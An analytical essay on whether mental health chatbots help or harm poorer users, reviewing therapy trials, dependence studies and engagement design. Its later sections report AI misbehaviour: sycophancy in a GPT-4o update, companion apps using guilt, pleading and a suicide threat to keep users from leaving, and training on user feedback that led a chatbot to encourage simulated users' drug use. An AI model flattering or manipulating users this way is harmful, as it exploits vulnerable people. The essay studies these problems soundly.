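The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built for treatment. It reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating compared with a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). New Atlas reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety. These figures include any improvement that would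 have happened without the chatbot.

The comparison with the waiting list is more informative. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports effect sizes of 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations for a trial of a generative chatbot whose description matches Therabot's. At the lower figure, the average chatbot user would have done better than about 74% of people on the waiting list.

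About three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other mental health treatment, so the result is relevant to people with a gap in care. That gap could have come from cost, a long wait or a preference for managing alone. Participants also used Therabot heavily, averaging about six hours and 260 messages each, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people tend to use self-directed digital mental health programmes much less outside research studies.

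Therabot's results don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, the chatbot most people use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ChatGPT and a therapy chatbot on 147 adults over three weeks. They asked one group to have nine conversations with ChatGPT and another to complete nine sessions with the therapy chatbot, while a third group received nothing.

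On a depression scale from 0 to 27, scores fell 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with nothing, and 2.7 points more with the therapy chatbot than with nothing. Both differences were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians generally consider meaningful to a patient. Anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression showed no clear change. The comparison between ChatGPT and nothing was exploratory, and over a third of participants did not complete the final questionnaire.

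This trial included few poorer people. Two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 16% had no more than a high school education, including 5 of the 60 people assigned to ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues adjusted for education but did not report results by education, and they had too few participants to estimate whether less educated users benefited equally.

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, a newer trial, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that their counselling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days. It also did better than educational material and a waiting list. Kuta and colleagues found no clear difference between their two chatbots, but their trial was too small to rule one out.

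The largest of these trials, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 0-to-21 scale had improved by about 2 points more with Kai than with either alternative. Kai also did better than group therapy on well-being, but not clearly better on depression.

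This is some evidence that a good chatbot can replace one kind of human care without loss. It is limited because the therapy that Kai outperformed did no better than a waiting list, with anxiety rising by 1.2 points in both groups. One-to-one therapy might have done better. Kai also combines several established therapies, and licensed clinicians review conversations that its software flags for signs of acute distress. A general-purpose chatbot does not offer the same structure or supervision.

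Shoshani and colleagues classed 171 of the students (18%) as having low socioeconomic status, of whom 47 were in the Kai group. The researchers did not test whether these students benefited as much as the others. All the students in the study were at university, so even the poorest had more education than many adults with low incomes.

Compared with the waiting list, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among very lonely students and 1.1 points among the least lonely. The reduction was also somewhat larger among students with little support from others (2.7 points) than among those with more support (2.1 points). The loneliest students wrote about twice as much to Kai each week, and students who sent more messages improved more. This doesn't show that heavier use caused the improvement, because students who felt they were getting better may have kept writing.

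If poverty often brings isolation, these results give some reason to expect poorer users to benefit at least as much. But a chatbot may ease loneliness without relieving money problems, since it cannot pay the rent or change someone's shifts.

The wider evidence on general-purpose models is limited. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of such models in clinical care. Only 7 collected new data as people used the models, while 37 used written cases or simulations. The reviewers conclude that "broad accessibility should not be mistaken for clinical readiness", particularly for therapy and crises. They excluded self-help outside clinical care, so their review does not show whether using ChatGPT in this way helps people.

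### A chatbot that leads to human care

Chatbots can also bring people to a therapist. The main example comes from England, where the National Health Service offers free talking therapy for anxiety and depression and most patients refer themselves. The company Limbic built a chatbot for the websites of these therapy services. It asks about symptoms, collects the details needed for a referral and passes this information to clinicians, but does not provide therapy.

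*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 services that introduced a chatbot with 14 similar ones that used an ordinary web form, covering about 129,400 patients in total. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and 6% in the others. In the version of the study published in 2024, referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people, according to Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*. A summary by Habicht's team, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, reports increases of 39% among Asian patients and 40% among Black patients.

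The services were not randomly assigned, and most of the researchers worked for Limbic. Percentages for very small groups are unstable, and an earlier version of the analysis put the rise among non-binary people at 235%. Habicht and colleagues attribute the gains among minorities partly to not having a human who might judge them. Sin points out that the web form involved no human either, and suggests the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people from giving up on a long list of questions.

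Habicht and colleagues analysed referrals by gender, sexuality and ethnicity, but not by income or area deprivation, so it is unknown whether poorer patients gained equally. Sin warns that online referral can miss the most marginalised people, including those with severe symptoms, little money or no internet access. More referrals could also just move the bottleneck from referral to treatment if the number of therapists stays the same.

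This approach depends on affordable care being available. In England a referral leads to free treatment, but an uninsured American who completes the same form may be told they need a therapist and be unable to pay for one.

### Countries with few clinicians

In many countries, the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all. Refoua and colleagues report that Kenya has roughly 100 psychiatrists for its 50 million people, or one for every 500,000. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Most people with depression go without adequate treatment even in rich countries, so gaps in care are not confined to the poor.

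Trials in such settings are few and small. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot with 60 Afghan women. One group used GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, another used GPT-4 without instructions, and a third was on a waiting list. The results suggest that the instructions mattered more than the model. If larger trials confirm this, access to a capable model alone may not be enough to fill a gap in care.

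*Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers* describes an eight-week trial in Malawi of an automated chatbot called Vitalk. The participants were health workers, who have jobs and training that many Malawians lack, so a trial in a poor country does not necessarily reach its poorest people. Refoua and colleagues write that models trained largely on Western material may lead users outside the West to describe their feelings in unfamiliar terms.

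### Restricting chatbots and two-tier care

Opponents of restrictions argue that taking chatbots away would most hurt people who have no alternative. Khaled El Shaarany, AXA's head of health and prevention, made a version of this argument when he told Iraola Iribarren that AI is free and available when someone is alone and unwell at one in the morning. As an insurer, AXA has an interest in cheap substitutes for therapy, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. He also compared general-purpose chatbots to a friend who knows a little about mental health, and said that platforms should be able to recognise danger and alert professionals.

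The argument holds only if some people have no better option and the chatbot does them more good than harm. The polls on cost support the first condition. The trials support the second for people with mild or moderate symptoms over a few weeks or months, but Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Some of the people who rely on chatbots most are therefore among those with the least evidence of benefit, and a bad answer during a crisis could harm them more than getting no answer.

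Refoua and colleagues' warning about a two-tier system is a different objection, and it applies even if chatbots help everyone who uses them. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for therapy at a public clinic, and 300 leave the list because a chatbot makes the wait bearable. The clinic's managers see a shorter list and decide not to hire another therapist. The chatbot filled a gap in care for each of the 300, but because they left the list, the shortage of therapists became permanent. An insurer could have the same effect by counting a chatbot as mental health cover.

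This could happen, but none of the surveys above could detect it, because they asked individuals about their own visits. Researchers would have to check whether funding, hiring and waiting times worsened more in places where chatbot use grew faster. The inverse care law held long before chatbots existed, and chatbots did not cause Kenya's shortage of psychiatrists.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the people who now use chatbots would otherwise have received human care. If so, a chatbot that weakens demand for that care could deprive them of years of better treatment. Otherwise, withholding the chatbot makes poorer people go without it to keep up pressure for reform that may not come. The first case is likely in countries with a growing public therapy service, and the second in countries with almost no therapists.

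The case against restricting chatbots also depends on the kind of restriction. A ban, or a law that limits AI therapy without funding an alternative, would take help away from the warehouse worker, while the analyst would still have a therapist. A rule requiring chatbots to handle crises safely would let the worker keep the nightly conversations. It would probably also matter more to the worker than to the analyst, because the worker has nobody else to notice when something is wrong.

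## Whether people with fewer resources are more likely to become dependent

The second premise is that people with fewer resources are more susceptible, meaning that the same amount and kind of chatbot use does them more harm. To test this, researchers have to compare poorer and richer people who use chatbots equally and see whether that use affects the poorer group more. If it does, income is a moderator, a factor that changes the size of an effect.

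Adjusting for income accounts for poorer people being depressed more often, whether or not they use chatbots. But it still produces one estimate of the effect of chatbot use for everyone, so it does not test whether people with fewer resources are more likely to become dependent.

The answer can also depend on how researchers express the effect. In an invented example, daily chatbot use causes depression, multiplying its odds by 1.29 in both income groups.

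| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed without daily use | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Depressed with daily use | 41.0% | 18.5% |
| Odds ratio | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Extra cases per 100 daily users | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The two groups are equally susceptible as measured by the odds ratio. But depression was already more common in the poorer group, so the same odds ratio means almost twice as many extra cases in that group. A health service would need to know this number to plan treatment.

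### Questionnaires, outages and lost contact

Most researchers measure dependence with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one scale for emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They used another for problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life.

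Other teams define dependence differently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that applied a theory of love to ChatGPT and another that treated dependence as a behavioural addiction. A person may score high on one scale but not on another, and someone ashamed of confiding in a chatbot may play down their feelings on all of them.

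Service outages let researchers see how people react when they lose access to a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied a Reddit community of about 2.5 million Character.AI users. Posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate of about 33 posts an hour during one outage, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many people wrote that they felt anxious, depressed or restless, and some wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities.

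At thirty times the usual rate, members made about 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. Some presumably posted only to find out whether the site was down for everyone, and members who were not upset had little reason to post. The posts therefore show that some users suffer during an outage, but not how many. Members of such a community are also unusual. In AISI's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. AISI does not break down either result by income.

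Companies can also change or retire a product. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily restored it (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, *Digital Companionship*, 2026). *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research finding that Replika users felt intense loss after its maker changed the app. ChatGPT users still had other models to talk to, so those who grieved for GPT-4o were probably attached to that particular model. Their distress differed from that of someone with nobody else to talk to.

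The third approach is to measure whether chatbot use displaces human contact, usually by asking how much time people spend with others. This can reveal harm that users have not noticed. But people also see less of their friends after an illness, a move or a change of shifts, and may use a chatbot more as a result. Low-paid workers often have little control over their hours, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a work schedule for the effect of a chatbot.

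Frequent use alone is a weak sign of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later.

### The route from low income to dependence

The argument for greater susceptibility is that people with little money have more distress, fewer confidants and fewer other sources of comfort, so they turn to a chatbot more often. Heavy use then leaves less time for other people, which makes the chatbot even more important.

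Some research supports the early steps, but most of it predates chatbots or has little to do with them. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) list low income among the risk factors for isolation and loneliness, along with living alone and lacking transport. *Tracking of depressed mood from adolescence into adulthood* notes that parents with low incomes face more sources of stress and find it harder to give their children material and emotional support.

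Research on phones offers a parallel. According to *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use*, parents who are short of money may be less able to provide other activities, leaving teenagers to rely on their phones for entertainment and company.

The last step is a feedback loop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, but continued use could further disconnect them from people offline and make them lonelier.

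Low income could also make dependence less likely. Someone with two jobs and a shared bedroom has less time and privacy for long conversations than someone who lives alone and works from home. Even if every step in the argument is correct on average, the overall effect of low income could be small.

### Few friends or many

The social compensation hypothesis holds that people with few close ties turn to other sources of connection, such as chatbots, to meet needs that their relationships do not. A hopeful version predicts that they also benefit most. Research on the early internet produced a rival view, often called "the rich get richer", in which people with many ties gain most from a new technology. For example, someone with good friends might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with one of them, which an isolated person cannot do.

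Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They measured social networks by asking how many friends and relatives each person could talk to about private matters. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

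People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. The estimated likelihood was roughly three percentage points higher for each standard deviation decrease in network size, or about two points on a scale from 2 to 12. The link was less certain when the researchers classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, and it disappeared when they used chats donated by 237 participants.

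Participants who mainly sought companionship also had lower well-being. The gap was about as large as the one between single participants and those in a relationship, and it was larger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. But intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

The results for network size are more direct evidence about susceptibility. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that using AI for companionship was associated with a larger drop in well-being among people with small social networks than among people with large ones. Having few confidants seemed to affect who sought companionship from AI (exposure) more than how they fared with it (susceptibility).

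Network size did matter for intensive use of any kind. Zhang and colleagues report that the benefit of having many friends was weaker among heavy users, and suggest that heavy use may undermine it. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity was associated with a rise in well-being of about 0.36 points among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and about 0.14 points among those with large ones (one standard deviation above). The result could also mean that people with few friends gained more from intensive use, as social compensation predicts. The statistics cannot distinguish between these interpretations, and a survey conducted at one time cannot show that chatbots caused either pattern.

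In a study with random assignment, Shoshani and colleagues found that the therapy chatbot Kai reduced anxiety most among the loneliest students. This is firmer support for social compensation, at least for a supervised product. Kai is very different from Character.AI, so lonely people may benefit from one chatbot but not another.

Loneliness and dependence don't always go together. Liu and colleagues studied 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. One of the seven types of user they identified was "socially fulfilled dependent users", whom a campaign aimed only at isolated people would miss.

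### The OpenAI–MIT trial

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether a chatbot's design affects loneliness and dependence. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format and conversation type. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Some people could talk about anything, while others received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology.

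| Assigned condition | Average minutes a day | Dependence after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Comparison group for the voices |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | Lower than with text |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | Lower than with text |
| Any topic | 6.02 | Comparison group for the topics |
| Personal topics | 5.12 | Lower than with any topic |
| Impersonal topics | 4.92 | Higher than with any topic among heavy users |

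The last column compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot. People assigned to voice were also less lonely at the end than those assigned to text, while those given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Surprisingly, personal conversations were associated with less dependence, which counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

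But holding usage time constant may make the voices look safer than they were, because they led people to talk for longer, which went with more dependence. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users.

Across all groups, average loneliness and socialising with other people fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both declines.

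In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a breakup in the second week could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

The trial also had few heavy or highly dependent users. After the first week, average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average use over the whole study was 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night might respond quite differently.

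Fang and colleagues explored whether outcomes differed with personal traits, although they had not designed the trial to test this. Older participants and those who had already used companion apps ended up more dependent, and people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others became lonelier. The traits they report do not include income or education.

### Two weeks without AI

Randomized experiments that take chatbots away from people give stronger evidence about displacement. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and others for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

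Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study ended, they were still less lonely than the others, but mood did not clearly differ at either point.

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI, so chatbots may displace human contact even when people don't treat them as friends.

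This kind of displacement depends on having someone to ask. A person surrounded by helpful colleagues may lose many small conversations to a chatbot, while someone who works alone at night has fewer to lose. Displacement could therefore do more harm to people with more social ties. But an isolated person might need each remaining conversation more. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness did not vary with daily AI use but was larger among people who had had an account for longer. They do not report whether it varied with income or education.

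The trial also resembled a planned outage, and on average it caused no clear emotional harm. This is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about dependent ones, because everyone who took part had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, and the people most distressed by that prospect had probably refused. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group, which could have distorted the comparison, although the researchers found similar results after correcting for this.

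### A year with Character.AI

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it at follow-up. Those who had mainly sought companionship at the start later used it more intensively. Both findings fit the feedback loop.

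People who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. They also did not estimate whether low well-being at the start led to heavier companion use later.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the app. Another 743 did not return, many of whom had left the platform through which the researchers recruited them, and the results could differ if they were included. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and Zhang and colleagues could correct only for differences they had measured. In both this study and their 2025 survey, they adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but not for income or education.

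That omission matters because poverty could produce the same results even if chatbots had no effect. Someone who can no longer afford to go out with friends may become depressed and start using a companion app in the evenings.

### Daily use and depression

The largest survey on AI use and depression recorded income and education. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. After adjustment for income, education and other traits, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (1.15 to 1.46).

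On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Perlis and colleagues describe these differences as modest. Once-a-day users scored higher than the heaviest users, whereas one might expect the reverse if AI use itself caused depression.

The survey asked about AI use in general, not emotional support specifically. Depressive symptoms were linked with personal use and not with use for work or school, but personal use includes looking up recipes as well as confiding in AI. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre raised the same problem, asking whether people were using AI for emotional advice, for information or to improve their writing.

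Daily use was more common among people with more resources. In the sample, 18% of those with household incomes of at least $100,000 used AI daily, compared with 7% of those with less than $25,000. Perlis and colleagues tested whether the association with depression varied by age and gender. It varied by age, appearing among people aged 25 to 64 but not clearly among younger or older adults. They did not test whether it varied by income or education, although the lowest income group included nearly 340 daily users, enough to look for a large difference.

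Reverse causation is a serious alternative. A depressed person may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot at night. Perlis and colleagues state that their results fit this sequence as well as one in which AI use causes depression. Both can happen, since a person may start using a chatbot because of low mood and the chatbot may then worsen that mood.

Reverse causation could also make poorer people wrongly appear more susceptible. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on mood, but poorer people turn to them mainly when distressed and richer people use them mainly for work. A survey that tested income as a moderator would then find that depression was much more strongly associated with chatbot use in the poorer group. Ruling this out would require a trial that randomly assigned chatbot use within each income group.

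### From loneliness to poverty

Most of this research is about loneliness, distress or small networks. The next table shows how the researchers treated income and education and which moderators they tested instead.

| Study | Income and education | Moderators tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Not in the main models | Gender, age, attachment, emotional avoidance and earlier chatbot use, among others |
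| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 survey | Not in the models | Network size, intensity of use and self-disclosure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 follow-up | Not in the models | None reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not reported as moderators | Daily use and length of time with an account |
| Perlis and colleagues | Adjusted for both | Age and gender |
| AISI | No breakdown reported | None reported |

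Even if poverty makes people lonely and loneliness makes them dependent, poverty's indirect effect on dependence is likely to be much weaker than either link. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, the share who mainly sought companionship was about three percentage points higher among people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller. If people with low incomes had networks a fifth of a standard deviation smaller than average (an invented figure), this would raise their share by only 0.6 points, from about 12% to 12.6%. Distress and a lack of other comforts could add to this, but researchers would have to measure those effects too.

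Lonely people also differ in ways that matter for dependence. A wealthy widower and an underpaid carer may have the same loneliness score, but the widower can pay for a therapist, a club or a trip to see his children. The carer is at greater risk if affordable alternatives protect people from dependence, while the widower is at greater risk if long, uninterrupted evenings alone make people dependent.

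Studies of heavy or attached users provide little evidence on whether people with fewer resources are more likely to become dependent. Ueda and colleagues found no clear income difference in heavy use, but their sample included only 99 heavy users. Surgo Health's best-known finding about its most attached young users was about bullying rather than resources.

Researchers have tested the role of social position more directly for phone and internet addiction, with conflicting results. *We can't afford the candy!*, a study of Chinese adolescents, cites earlier work in which frequent use of social networks was linked to internet addiction only among people of lower status, as would be expected if they were more susceptible. The study itself found the reverse for a different risk factor, parents' lies about money, which was linked to phone addiction only among teenagers from better-off families.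 Higher status may therefore protect against some risks and not others, and it is unclear which pattern chatbots would follow.

The closest direct evidence on AI comes from a survey of 3,283 university students in China, mostly in the Guangxi region. In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) asked the students how far they agreed with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious." They also measured three kinds of family resources: money and possessions, parents' education and cultural life, and parents' social connections. None had a robust association with this anxiety after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

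This is evidence against a large gradient in dependence on AI, but it is only limited evidence about emotional dependence. A student who wanted AI's help with an essay due the next morning might well agree with the statement, and only 19.3% of the students used AI for chat or companionship. Cao and colleagues also tested whether poorer students were more anxious without AI, but did not test whether the same use made them more anxious than richer students.

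Those two questions could have different answers, because students from richer families used AI slightly more often and frequent users were more anxious without it. Equal anxiety could therefore hide somewhat greater susceptibility among poorer students, but only about 0.01 standard deviations, the product of the two associations (0.068 and 0.151). A larger problem is that everyone in the survey had reached university, so it leaves out the young adults with the least education.

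## Whether poorer users get products that push engagement harder

The third premise is that low-resource groups get riskier chatbots. This could happen if poorer people choose different products than richer people do, or if they use the free version of a product whose paid version is safer.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Product teams often use A/B tests to increase engagement. A team gives a changed version of the chatbot to a small random share of users, leaves everyone else on the old version, and compares how many people in each group come back or how long they stay. If the new version does better, the team releases it to everyone.

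In a hypothetical test, 60.0% of users return the next day after using the old version of a chatbot, and 60.6% return after using a warmer one. For a product with 100 million users, that difference is 600,000 more people returning. The test can't show whether they came back because the chatbot helped them or because they felt guilty about staying away.

Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If part of the score comes from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, training favours replies that please people in the moment. Someone who has just described a quarrel may well click thumbs-up on a reply that takes their side. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy.

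Both mechanisms contributed to an update of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

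OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a similar account from a New York Times investigation, which found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder, the Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days of the update, and they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are.

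The GPT‑4o update was not aimed at poorer people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, reports that the company had made its chatbot safer by November 2025.

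OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. That is reasonable when people want a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, but when someone talks to a chatbot about loneliness every night, the return visits could reflect either help or dependence.

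### Where engagement becomes manipulation

A company can optimise for engagement without manipulating anyone, for example by giving better answers, and a chatbot can manipulate people even if nobody tuned it to.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) give an example of the second in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which they interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman had been using a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. When she tried to end the relationship, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat may have come from the character's description rather than from any attempt by the company to keep her using the app.

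When another woman in the study logged back in after several years, the greeting included "I've missed you." A warm greeting is usually harmless, but a user who half believes this one, rather than taking it as politeness, may feel guilty about staying away again.

Whether a reminder helps the user depends on whose purpose it serves. A nightly prompt to fill in a sleep diary, requested by the user, helps them do something they want to do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps and found that three give users virtual money for opening the app each day. This reward encourages a daily visit whether or not the user has anything to talk about.

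A plea not to leave is the clearest case of manipulation. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi, one of the five apps, that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it, the reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and a statement that it would miss them deeply. Such a plea doesn't appeal to the user's own interests, but works by making them feel responsible for a program's feelings.

A useful test is whether a message would still work on someone who knew exactly why the software produced it. A reminder to take medication would still work, but a plea would lose most of its effect.

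Researchers differ on which designs count as manipulative. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) include replies that steer people towards prolonged or repeated interaction, which could cover an ordinary follow-up question. Rauh and colleagues had two people examine each app, and the two disagreed about 6% of the features they recorded and 12% of those that fitted none of the established categories. Some of these disagreements were about when a common design becomes harmful, so a count of manipulative features depends partly on the reviewers' judgment.

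### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The best measurements of manipulation concern the moment when a user says goodbye, which gives the software a clear signal that the user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, began by measuring how often users say goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, they did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

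The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

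The study's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%. Flourish was the only one of the six apps that did not sell premium extras. One app is not enough evidence that having less to sell prevents manipulation, but Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied the user was hurting the companion (21%), pressed for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few ignored the goodbye.

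De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
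| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the hint kept people about 80 seconds longer.

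Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after any of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the reply about physical restraint and 70 after the companion said it needed the user. After the hint it was 43, not clearly different from the neutral farewell. A team that ran A/B tests on return visits might therefore drop the clinging replies and keep the hint.

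Guilt did not explain any of the effects in these experiments, but the participants had no existing relationship with the companion, and guilt may matter more after months of conversation. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had to keep swearing that she loved her companion because its messages kept questioning whether she did. Another read her companion's reply to her farewell and wondered whether she should delete the app after all. The study had only 16 participants, so it shows that such exchanges happen but not how often.

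### Training that singles out a few users

In principle, a chatbot could behave well with most people and manipulate only those who are easiest to influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally how this could happen without anyone intending it. The researchers had a small model with safety training talk to simulated users, played by other language models, and trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated the process several times, each time starting with the newly trained version.

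In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. The users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot had learned to give this encouragement.

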